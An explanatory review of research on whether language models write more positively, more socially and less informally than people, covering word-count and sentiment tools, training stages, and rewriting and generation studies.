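# Do language models make text more positive, more social and less informal, and does training cause it?

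## Register, word counts and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to draft and revise letters, essays, stories and messages to friends. People often complain that the results all sound alike. They find the writing cheerful, considerate and tidy, without the slang and unfinished thoughts of ordinary talk. Those who complain often say that companies train the models to write this way.

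The complaint combines three claims, each of which could be true or false separately. The first is that models use more positive wording than people do, a positivity shift. The second is that they use more social language, which includes words about people and relationships, politeness, and displayed empathy. The third is that they use fewer conversational markers, the features typical of talk and casual writing: contractions, fillers, slang, "yeah", swearing, and chat abbreviations. For example, a letter of condolence is social without being cheerful, and a football fan's message after a win may be cheerful and full of swearing.

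*A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (Sandler, Choung and colleagues, 2024) compared about 19,500 human dialogues with matching ones between two copies of ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model. The chatbot dialogues scored higher on social behaviour and on a summary measure of emotional tone, but the two sets did not differ significantly on the separate measures of positive and negative emotion.

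### Register

Linguists use the term register for a way of using language tied to a situation, such as chatting, reporting or writing to an employer. An online guide from the University of Bamberg describes a register by its situation, the linguistic features found throughout it, and the functional relationship between the two. The situation is more basic than the features. Friends who are chatting share a background and a setting, so they can say "it" and "there" without explanation, whereas a reporter writes for strangers and has to spell things out. According to the same guide, the frequency of a single feature cannot reliably tell registers apart, so analysts need to look at features that occur together. A fall in contractions alone is therefore weak evidence that a text has become more formal.

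The linguist Douglas Biber devised the standard method for analysing many features of a text at once. Software tags each text for 66 or 67 lexical and grammatical features, and factor analysis, a statistical method that groups features that rise and fall together, reduces them to six dimensions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) uses these dimensions to compare models with people. The dimension most relevant to informality runs from "involved" to "informational" production. Second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs such as "assume" and "believe" move a text toward the involved end. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) instead compares the features one by one, as rates per 1,000 words. The features include nominalizations, nouns built from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness"), which are common in dense expository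 prose.

### Dictionaries and sentiment scores

Biber's features describe grammar and register but don't directly measure how cheerful a text is. To measure positivity and social language, researchers mostly use word-category counts, the share of a text's words that fall in a dictionary category. The best-known tool is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which has over 100 dictionaries. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words and 10 affiliation words, such as "together", which scores 5.0% for positive emotion and 1.0% for affiliation. A word can count in several categories, as "celebrate" does in positive emotion and achievement.

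The NRC lexicon works the same way with a different word list. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* describes it as covering 14,182 words, each scored 0 or 1 for positive, negative and eight emotions, including joy, fear and trust. The emotions also include anger and disgust, so a rise in "emotion words" counted with this lexicon does not by itself show that text has become more positive.

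Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016) built each of the 200 categories in *Empath* from a few seed words. They searched 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction for words that occur in similar contexts, then had crowd workers filter the candidates. Empath's counts correlate at 0.906 with those of comparable LIWC categories. This supports the word lists, but both tools ignore how words combine in a sentence, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

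VADER, a sentiment scorer for social media, takes some account of the sentence. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, had ten people rate each candidate word, emoticon and abbreviation from −4 to +4 and kept about 7,500 of them. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust the values. Exclamation marks, capitals and words like "extremely" strengthen them (a word like "marginally" weakens them), "but" shifts weight to whatever follows it, and a negation flips the sign. The program adds up the adjusted values to a sum *s* and converts it to a "compound" score between −1 and +1:

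compound = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

On tweets these scores correlated with the average human judgment at 0.881, about as well as a single human rater's did (0.888).

### One message, scored by hand

Suppose someone types this to a friend:

> hey, I'm gonna be late again, sorry. The train's stuck and I can't get a signal half the time. Yeah I know it's not great. Don't wait for me, just start, and I'll grab whatever's left when I get there.

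A polished rewrite might read:

> I apologize, but I will be late again this evening. My train has been delayed, and the signal is unreliable. Please begin without me and enjoy a wonderful dinner together. I appreciate your patience, and I will be happy to have whatever remains when I arrive. Thank you for understanding.

The table gives rates per 100 words, with raw counts in brackets. Contractions are words in which an apostrophe replaces letters. The positive words are "great" in the original and "enjoy", "wonderful", "appreciate" and "happy" in the rewrite. "Please" and "thank" count as politeness words.

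| Per 100 words | Original (40 words) | Rewrite (50 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 17.5 (7) | 0 (0) |
| First-person pronouns | 15 (6) | 14 (7) |
| Positive words | 2.5 (1) | 8 (4) |

Researchers report rates rather than counts because texts differ in length. The rewrite, for example, has one more first-person pronoun than the original but a lower rate of them, because it is longer.

The one positive word counted in the original is an error, because the sender wrote "not great" and a plain dictionary count ignores the "not". *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), a review of studies that use such tools, gives a similar example, in which LIWC finds positive emotion in "This is not good". VADER handles negation better. In the version distributed by Hutto, Klein and colleagues in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, a negation among the three preceding words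 multiplies a word's value by −0.74, which turns the 3.1 of "great" into about −2.3. But this code misses the negation in "The food here isn't really all that great", an example from Hutto and Gilbert, because "isn't" is four words before "great".

Both methods fail on irony. If the sender had written "Great, the train's stuck again", every tool described here would have found a positive word. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019), a paper on customer-service conversations, cites earlier work on user-written opinion in which irony caused about 35% of a classifier's errors. Words with several senses also cause errors. For example, LIWC counts "mad" as anger even in "he's mad for her".

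Politeness is even harder to count, because much of it consists of ordinary words. "Don't wait for me, just start" is a considerate thing to write to people sitting in front of their dinner, but it contains no word that would be on a politeness list. A rewrite with "please" and "thank you" would score higher while making much the same offer. A count of polite words can therefore rise without anyone becoming more considerate. Displayed empathy has the same problem, which is why studies of it often use human ratings.

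Text length affects both LIWC and VADER. LIWC's makers call it "a relatively crude instrument" and recommend skepticism about texts under 25 to 50 words, roughly the length of these two messages. One more contraction in the original would move the rate by about 2 points. LIWC's percentages are unstable in short texts, whereas VADER's compound score has a bias that depends on length. If a text has one "good" in every sixty words and nothing else that VADER recognizes, its compound score is 0.44 at sixty words and 0.93 at three hundred. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* recommends the compound score as a measure for a given sentence, and researchers who apply it to whole documents can mistake length for positivity. The dialogues that Sandler and colleagues compared using LIWC averaged 58 words for people and 300 for the chatbots. LIWC's percentages correct for most of that difference, which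 a compound score would not have done.

Word counts can still be useful. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, recommends comparing large bodies of text, drawing no conclusions from single sentences, and making claims about the use of emotion words rather than about emotion. In a comparison, errors that affect both sides equally largely cancel out. They may not cancel here, because if people use irony and understatement more than models do, dictionary counts will be wrong more often for human text.

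### From base model to assistant

Whether training causes any of these shifts depends on what "training" covers, since a chatbot goes through several kinds of it.

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Developers feed it a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model has no fixed style, and will usually continue a forum quarrel as a quarrel and a legal contract as a contract. Researchers like to use base models as a reference point for that reason, but recent ones may have learned partly from text that other models wrote. Milička and colleagues therefore value an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, which they compare to steel made before the first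 atomic tests, when there was no fallout to contaminate it.

Supervised fine-tuning is the first step of post-training, which is all training after the base model. It trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with answers that people or other models wrote for this training. The model learns the style of those answers as well as their content, so if the examples avoid slang and open with a friendly sentence, the model's answers will too.

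Preference tuning trains a model on choices between answers instead of on example answers. The model produces two or more answers to a request, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more probable. The two best-known forms are RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which typically uses a separate scoring model, and DPO (direct preference optimization), which adjusts the model directly on the pairs. Tone can change even when the judges choose answers for other reasons. If the more accurate answers in the pairs are also the more courteous ones, training can reinforce courtesy along with accuracy.

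A reward model is the scoring model that RLHF uses. Developers train it on the recorded choices so that it gives any answer a number, and they usually assume that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A slight taste for warm openings among the judges can in this way become a steady pressure on every answer, even to requests where no judge would have minded either way. Later rounds of reinforcement learning may take their scores from elsewhere, for instance from tests that check whether a program runs, and such tests do not reward tone directly.

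Many studies compare a base model with an "instruction-tuned" one, a label for a model that has been through some mixture of these steps. Such a comparison can show that post-training changed the style, but not which step changed it. To find that out, researchers have to compare models saved after each step, which is possible only when developers release them.

### Three senses of "bias"

People who call a model's style biased may mean one of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the style differs from a human baseline, that training produced it without anyone intending it, or that it departs from what the user wanted.

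To show that model text differs from human text, a researcher needs examples of both written for the same situation, and some idea of how much human writing itself varies. Milička and colleagues split human texts in two and had models continue the first part. Before looking at the models, they compared the two human parts and found that the second parts were 1.5 points closer to the informational end of Biber's first dimension. A model continuation that shifts by the same amount therefore does not differ from the human baseline on that dimension.

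Testing whether training causes the change requires comparing the same model before and after a training stage. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, the base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most grammatical features at rates close to those of human writers, while the instruction-tuned versions differed much more. This is good evidence that post-training changed the style, but it does not show whether the change was unintended. A company may well want a courteous assistant, and only its stated aims or internal decisions can show whether it did.

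To judge whether a text departs from what the user wanted, we need to know the request and, ideally, what the user thinks of the result. The clearest cases are when the user asked for very little. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models told to make minimal edits to essays still cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. The message about the train is a less clear case. The rewrite would be about right if the sender had asked for a version fit for future parents-in-law, even though it is far from the way people text.

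The choice of human baseline can determine the result of a comparison. One of the two collections behind *Do LLMs write like humans?* took its fiction from public-domain books on Project Gutenberg, so part of any gap there may reflect differences between older and present-day prose. Rewriting experiments use the original text as the baseline, and the choice of originals can change even the direction of the effect. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three current models rewrite personal narratives from several sources. The rate of contractions fell steeply in transcribed oral histories, with a Cohen's d of −1.15 (a difference measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large), but rose slightly in written recollections that were fairly formal to begin with.

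## What changes when a model rewrites a person's text

In a rewriting experiment, researchers have a model revise a text that a person wrote, then measure both versions. The original writer, the topic and the occasion stay the same, so they cannot explain why one version has fewer contractions or more cheerful words. Comparisons between separate collections of human and model writing cannot fully rule out such explanations, since the people may have written about different things than the model did.

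The design cannot show which part of training causes a change, because the models that people use for rewriting have been through all of it. Van Nuenen acknowledges that the experiment on personal narratives cannot separate the effects of pretraining data, instruction tuning, alignment procedures and a company's default settings. Editing also usually makes a text tidier, whoever does it, so a change is specific to models only if people revising the same text would not have made it.

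### A more formal register

For that experiment, van Nuenen drew 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from a collection that includes transcribed oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, which makes 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second was just to rewrite it, and the third was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The table gives some of the changes under the first prompt, averaged over the three models. Function words are grammatical words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns.

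| Feature | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |

Contractions fell by almost a third but have the smallest d in the table because the loss varied greatly from story to story. (The first three values of d are not strictly comparable with the last three, because the first three are divided by the spread of the individual changes and the last three by the spread among texts.) Each of the 13 features in the study moved in the same direction for all three models, although GPT-5.4 changed the stories much less than the other two. Its average d, ignoring the sign, was 0.60, compared with 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

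In one of the clearer examples, a post about a breakup, GPT-5.4 changed "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying" to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The rewrite keeps every emotional word but removes the contractions and adds a comma that breaks up the run of clauses. Across the whole set, the rewrites also put more distance between the narrator and the events. Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" became more common (d = 0.49), as did abstract nouns (d = 0.58), while connectives such as "because" became rarer (d = −0.47).

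The loss of contractions depended heavily on the kind of text. The fall in the oral histories was about twice as large as in the Reddit posts (d = −0.53), and the written recollections changed little on average (−0.11). The number of contractions in the originals doesn't explain why the oral histories lost more than the Reddit posts, because the Reddit posts started with more (4.2 against 3.5 per 100 words). Perhaps the models turn transcribed speech into written prose because a transcript looks unfinished. In one oral history, an actuary talks about what healthcare costs are "gonna be" next year, and Gemini's version has "accurately forecasting healthcare costs".

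Van Nuenen takes the slight rise reported for the recollections as a sign that models pull both formal and informal texts toward a common register. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise appears in a breakdown for GPT-5.4 alone, and in the same breakdown contractions rise in the Reddit posts, the most informal of the three sources.

The wording of the request made little difference. With "rewrite" in place of "improve", the average effect was 1.16 instead of 1.11, and every feature moved the same way. This matters because someone who asks for an improvement has arguably asked for polish, whereas someone who asks for a rewrite has not. The instruction to preserve the author's voice did help, reducing the average effect by 32%, to 0.76. It reduced the rise in emotion words by about 55%, but the fall in first-person pronouns by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen concludes that users have more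 control over what a model adds than over what it takes away. Contractions are an awkward exception, since under this prompt their average change was about zero, and GPT-5.4 and Claude even added a few. (Other ways of restoring a writer's style come later.)

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes human editing, which the evidence above lacks. It uses a 2021 collection of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, which predates ChatGPT. Each student wrote a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a Claude Haiku model). When the prompt asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and determiners such as "the" and "this" by 25–50%, and increased adjectives by 57–90%. The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by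 less than 5%.

That is strong evidence that the models were doing more than ordinary revision. The students were revising their own work and presumably liked some of it, so a professional editor with no attachment to the drafts might have cut more, but probably wouldn't have cut half of the pronouns.

The same paper reports a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. 45 worked without a model, and 55 could use gpt-4o-mini as they wished. About half of the second group took little or no text from it. The essays of those who relied on it heavily had 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than those of the group without a model, and the proportion that took no side was 69% higher. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. This is weaker evidence than the student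 essays provide. The trial randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and those who let it write the essay may have had less to say about money in the first place.

### Warmer emails

Workplace email is better evidence about social language than stories or essays, whose writers have no particular recipient to be kind to. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the player acts as a human resources officer and emails employees about awkward matters, such as refusing a new engineer a private office. They analysed more than 600 emails by people and models, and had models rewrite the human ones. Gemini 3 Flash then rated every paragraph for empathy and formality, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

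The human emails varied widely in empathy and formality. The rewrites shifted toward high scores on both, and the emails that started farthest from those scores changed the most. In one scenario, the company wants an employee with a new baby to return to the office. A player wrote to him that the company was "very rigid" and made no exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite opened by congratulating him on the birth of his son, and scored 5 points higher for empathy and 1.8 higher for formality.

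This result warrants caution. Nguyen and colleagues compared Gemini's ratings with those of two people on only four emails, too few to establish that a high score corresponds to anything a recipient would feel. Some players were also clearly joking. One email, which read in full "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem", got the lowest score on both scales, and almost any revision would have raised it. More importantly, the instructions for the private-office scenario ask the player for a "warm, professional email", so a model that writes one has done what the player was told to do.

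The result of another test in the paper is harder to explain by the situation. The researchers asked a Qwen 3 model to rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 on both scales. It failed until they added blunt human emails to the prompt as examples. For that model, at least, an explicit request was not enough to remove its default warmth and formality.

The emails are the best evidence from rewriting that models add social language, but they cover only displayed empathy, in a setting where writers are expected to be considerate. This evidence is consistent with the loss of first-person pronouns in the stories and essays, because an email can express more concern for its reader while referring to its writer less.

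### Rewrites that resemble each other

If models pull every text toward one style, the rewrites should differ from one another less than the originals did. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, using 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT. Three models of an earlier generation (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) rewrote the texts under two prompts, one asking for a rephrasing and the other for the best grammar and syntax. The researchers averaged five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure into a complexity score for each text, then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

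The variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and source, and ten of those falls were statistically significant. The largest fall, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. A press release for the version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), puts the reduction at 21–50%. Results were more mixed in four further collections. Variance fell in all six tests on speeches from the US Congress, but GPT-3.5 left it practically unchanged in a set of student essays, and no test was statistically significant for a small collection of 57 people's reactions to news articles.

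Sourati and colleagues also looked for the same narrowing outside the laboratory, in several hundred thousand stories, local news articles and abstracts from 2018 onward. Variance declined in all three after the release of ChatGPT. I would not make much of this, because the abstracts were already growing more alike before then.

The link with AI use is weaker still. For the Reddit stories, the estimated share of AI writing predicted a later drop in variance at one of the 20 time lags the researchers tested, about as many as chance would produce.

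Writers' traits are harder to infer from more uniform texts. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer traits such as age, gender, personality and moral values from people's original writing, then applied them to the rewrites. The classifiers' scores dropped by about six points on average but stayed at or above chance level. According to Nature Asia, rewriting weakened the association between pronoun use and extraversion, while negative-emotion words remained associated with neuroticism. So these models did not erase the emotional differences between writers, even when they made other parts of the style more uniform.

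Van Nuenen tried to match each story rewritten by newer models to its source among all 300 originals, using style alone. Chance would give 0.3% correct matches. GPT-5.4's rewrites reached 14.3%, Claude's 1.7% and Gemini's 1.0%. A comparison with human revisions would have been useful, since nobody knows how often this method would match them to their sources. When asked to preserve the author's voice, Claude stayed closer to the originals on average than when asked simply to improve the text, but the stylistic spread among its rewrites shrank more, by 16% compared with 9%.

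*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* plots the student essays by meaning, so that similar essays lie close together. The students' own revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, so this convergence was toward a region that no human essay occupied rather than toward the middle of human writing.

### Positive words and negative words

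The same essays provide the most direct count of positive wording. Measured with the NRC lexicon, the models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, whereas the students' revisions typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%. Because negative words also rose, the increase in positive words is not by itself clear evidence that the essays became more positive. The paper's introduction describes the models as "roughly doubling" both kinds of sentiment, which would require increases of about 100%, well above the reported figures.

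Whether rewriting makes text more positive depends on how much positive words increase relative to negative ones. If the same model had the largest rise in positive words and the smallest rise in negative words, its ratio of positive to negative words would have risen by 24% (1.54 / 1.24 = 1.24). If the same model had the smallest rise in positive words and the largest rise in negative words, the ratio would hardly have changed (1.37 / 1.38 = 0.99). The shift toward positive words was therefore modest at most, and there may have been none.

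Some of the increase on both sides probably has nothing to do with emotion, because emotion dictionaries contain mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the models replaced function words with words of these kinds. As a rough estimate for the stories, suppose half the words are function words. An 8.4% fall takes them from 50 to 45.8 per hundred, so all other words rise from 50 to 54.2, also by 8.4%. The density of emotion words would then rise by about 8% even if those other words were no more emotional than before. That is more than half of the 14% increase van Nuenen found. The rest may be a real increase in emotion, but van Nuenen counts all emotion words together, so it could reflect more joy, more grief or both.

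The models also sometimes changed the essays' arguments. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model told to correct only the grammar added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". Revisions tended to be more supportive of the technology, so some of the new positive words may express a different opinion rather than a more cheerful tone. Because the essays were all on one topic, it is impossible to tell how many.

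*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also compares how favourably people and models judge the same work, though this comparison doesn't involve rewriting. It covers about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detector attributed to a model. The models' reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human reviews. This small difference of 0.3 points suggests that the models were more lenient, although the abstract reports it as a full point.

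### Sentiment that moves toward neutral

Studies that score the sentiment of whole texts, instead of counting emotion words, mostly find no rise in positivity. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several models improve argumentative texts, including essays from the same collection about self-driving cars. They tested for a positivity bias and found none. They looked most closely at a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, whose rewriting lowered average polarity from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1. Polarity fell by more than a fifth in 46% of the texts and rose by that much in 27%.

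A text can gain many positive words while a score based on the balance of positive and negative words barely changes, because negative words increase too. Suppose an essay has six positive and three negative words per hundred, and a rewrite increases them by 45% and 31%, the midpoints of the ranges above. The rewrite then has 8.7 positive and 3.9 negative words per hundred, but the positive share of all emotion words rises only from 67% to 69%. This does not explain why polarity went down, which may be due to the different models and prompts.

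A fall from 0.13 to 0.11 doesn't establish a pull toward neutral either. The originals were slightly positive on average, so a model that made every text slightly more negative would give the same result. Distinguishing the two requires texts with strong feelings in both directions. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* describes such a study, which Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025. Using a set of 50,000 tweets about climate change, they had models rephrase tweets and compared sentiment scores before and after. Strongly positive tweets became less positive, and strongly negative ones became less negative. The pattern held across different models and prompts, including prompts that told the model to preserve the sentiment, and it also appeared in Amazon reviews.

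This is better evidence that rewriting moves both positive and negative text toward neutral, though part of the effect could come from the measurement. Sentiment tools make errors, and a tweet's extreme score is often partly due to one. The error tends to disappear when the tool scores a reworded version, even if the feeling is unchanged. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make extreme tweets look milder, but it would also make some mild tweets look more extreme, so it should not by itself shift the whole collection toward neutral. ScienceBlog reports that rephrased text was consistently more neutral, which suggests that measurement error does not fully explain the change.

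The German texts in Huber and Niklaus's study became markedly more positive after rewriting, while the English texts became slightly less positive. The German texts were very short arguments, mostly neutral and more often negative than positive. Both changes are roughly what one would expect if models pull texts toward a point slightly above neutral. But this is only a hint, because the German texts differ from most of the English ones in length as well as language, and the sentiment scores for the two languages work differently.

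### Does formality itself soften sentiment?

The neutral tone may be a side effect of formality. People express strong feeling with exclamation marks, capitals, slang and swearing, and formal text uses few of these. A tool such as VADER would give a milder score to a rewrite that only removed the exclamation marks and capitals.

In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) study formality transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence at a different level of formality without changing its meaning. They argue that changing the formality also changes the sentiment, because formal language favours politeness and distance over emotional expression. In their analysis, sentiment shifted in 14% to 24.5% of sentences, depending on the kind of writing, and they describe these shifts as softening.

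Those numbers do not show that formality softens text, because the prompts instruct the model to turn formal sentences into informal ones. Several prompts also require emotion. The one for live reactions specifies "strong emotional expressions", and the one for reviews specifies clearly positive or negative sentiment. The lowest rate, 14%, came from the only prompt that requested just an informal sentence. That figure suggests that formality and sentiment are hard to separate completely, but it does not show what happens when a model makes a text more formal.

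Other experiments count against a simple trade-off between formality and emotion. In the personal stories, formality and emotion words increased in the same rewrites, and in the workplace emails formality increased along with displayed empathy. The breakup post became more formal but kept the words "lost", "hurt" and "crying". It did lose its breathless rhythm, and van Nuenen argues that this turns distress into composed reflection. Readers might well agree, but none took part in that study, and a word count cannot detect the difference. Most plausibly, making a text more formal reduces its intensity by changing its punctuation, slang and rhythm, but does not determine whether its words become more positive or more negative. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask a model for formal and informal versions of the same texts, without mentioning emotion, and have people rate both.

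### More positive, more emotional, or toward a common middle?

"More emotional" is the weakest of the three descriptions. It relies on dictionary counts that rise partly because rewrites contain fewer function words, and the study of tweets found that strong feelings became milder in the rewrites. "More positive" partly fits the student essays, because positive words increased more than negative ones, but average polarity did not rise in the English arguments.

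The findings on sentiment best fit a shift toward a common middle, which may be slightly positive rather than neutral. This also explains why the direction of change varies so much between studies. The emails in the workplace game were often curt or hostile, and rewriting made them warmer. Enthusiastic and angry tweets both became calmer. On this account, a model would make a blunt refusal warmer and a delighted message after a football match calmer, so the average change would depend mainly on which kind of text the researchers had collected.

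In formality, the rewrites converge on prose with longer words, fewer pronouns and usually fewer contractions than the originals. The evidence that rewrites reduce conversational markers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make text more positive in general, though the size of the reduction depends on how conversational the original was.

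## How text written by models differs from text written by people

Researchers also have models write new text, often conversations, and compare it with text written by people. A model's own habits should be easier to see in new text, which is based only on a request, than in a rewrite, which takes its subject and much of its mood from the original.

These comparisons are weakened by the fact that the writer is seldom the only difference. For example, if a researcher collects restaurant reviews from a website and asks a model for a thousand more, the people will tend to have written after a very good or very bad meal, while the model has only the prompt "write a restaurant review". If the model's reviews are more cheerful, that may be because its prompt didn't mention a bad meal. A prompt that mentioned cold soup and a forty-minute wait might remove the difference. Length also affects the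 comparison, because a model that writes five sentences where people write one has more room for greetings and thanks.

The best studies reduce these problems by having people and models respond to the same post or situation. Others compare collections of human and model text that are only loosely similar.

### Positivity depends on the model

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models talk among themselves in 4,400 simulated chatrooms. Each participant received a topic and a role, such as a 34-year-old marketing coordinator, and either replied in two or three sentences or stayed silent. The human baseline came from two older collections of chats between pairs of crowd workers: PersonaChat, where the workers played characters described in short profiles, and TopicalChat, where they read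 articles before chatting.

The models' messages were more positive on average than the human ones, as scored by VADER. In two-person chats, every model was more positive than the people in both collections, except that OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from the people in TopicalChat. Both o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through a problem before answering, were less positive than the other six models.

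LIWC, however, counted fewer emotion words in the models' messages than in the human ones. Both results can be true because LIWC's general emotion category adds positive and negative words together, whereas VADER measures the balance between them. The models also used fewer negations and fewer expressions of disagreement, so these conversations are more accurately described as low in conflict than as very joyful.

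Some of the gap in VADER scores may arise because the compound score tends to be higher for longer texts. Bian and colleagues scored whole messages, so if people wrote shorter messages than models did, their scores would be lower for that reason alone.

Thirty of the 50 topics in each setting were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. One would expect these to produce more disagreement than small talk between crowd workers, but the model-written text contained less.

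Simulated groups may also exaggerate the shift toward positive text. In chats between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five participants. This is probably because each copy matches the tone of the friendly messages before its own, so a group can produce more positive text than a single copy would.

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) reports a closer comparison, in which people and models answered the same 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. Seven models answered in the role of, for instance, a Muslim, a woman or a supporter of one of the two main parties, and people from those groups answered as themselves. The researchers scored the answers with labMT, a dictionary that rates words for happiness from 1 to 9. The models' answers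 averaged 5.99 and the people's 5.60. Replacing about one scored word in ten, each time swapping a word rated 3 for one rated 7, would produce a gap of that size.

The models used "freedom", "harmony" and "support" more often than people did, and "violence", "corruption" and "criticism" less often. The subject matter may explain part of this. One topic was Bangladesh's Liberation War of 1971, and "liberation" also raised the models' average, so a model's text could seem happier just because it named the war. The subject matter explains the shortage of negative words less easily, since the questions dealt with coups, assassinations and communal violence, and people used such words freely in their answers. Raters also found the human answers more credible, scoring them 6.21 out of 7, compared with 5.48 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model.

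In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) found a much less uniform shift towards positive text. They asked three models for interviews and tweets in African American English, then compared these with 272 real interviews and about 110,000 real tweets. The average VADER sentiment score per sentence was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Gemma 2, 0.160 for Llama 3 and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini. Only GPT-4o-mini was clearly more positive than people, with a share of positive sentences almost 20 percentage points higher.

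Length is also a problem when scoring single sentences. In the interviews, GPT-4o-mini's sentences averaged about 92 characters, Llama's 73, Gemma's 68 and people's 60, and the sentiment scores followed the same order. Length probably does not explain the whole difference in sentiment, because GPT-4o-mini's sentences in the tweets were about as long as people's.

Text can also score as positive when its content is unflattering. The models' interviews were full of absent fathers, poverty and gangs, but often became uplifting stories in which basketball or the army offered a way out. Dunlap and McCoy describe the result as melodramatic. A reader would hardly call these stories cheerful, but a dictionary-based count would still include the positive words in their uplifting parts.

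These studies support a shift toward positivity in many models, but not all. Gemma 2, Llama 3 and, against one baseline, o3 show almost no shift, which is evidence against the idea that positivity is inherent to language models. Bian and colleagues suspect that the preference data used in tuning causes the shift, in which case it could differ between developers.

### Informality on social media

Social media is a hard test of conversational style because people there write short, careless and often rude messages. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. Most of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received a post and a description of a user, which GPT-4o had written from that user's earlier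 replies. The model had to answer the post in one sentence, as that user would.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from an equal number of human ones. It was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Replies on X were the hardest to tell apart.

High accuracy shows that a difference exists but not what it is, so Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret. The features included word length, emoji, hashtags, VADER scores and toxicity (an automatic estimate of how abusive a text is). Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all the models on all three platforms. Hashtags and emoji also helped identify model text on X, and the number and length of words helped on Bluesky and Reddit. A separate analysis with Empath found differences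 in categories such as positive emotion, affection and optimism.

The models may well have been more polite and cheerful than people writing online, but the analysis does not establish this. A feature helps a classifier whenever the two groups differ on it, whichever group has more of it, so a model that used too many insults would be as easy to detect as one that used none. The features also do not include counts of contractions or slang, so the study provides only indirect evidence about most conversational markers.

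More direct evidence comes from the chatrooms of Bian and colleagues, in which people used significantly more of LIWC's informal words (swearing, fillers and chat abbreviations) than the models did. The invented participants may account for some of the gap. In half of the simulations the models made up the participants' roles, and 27% to 62% of these roles were professional, depending on the model, whereas professionals make up about 10% of the world's workforce. A chatroom of software engineers and teachers would probably contain less slang than a representative one, whether people or models wrote the messages.

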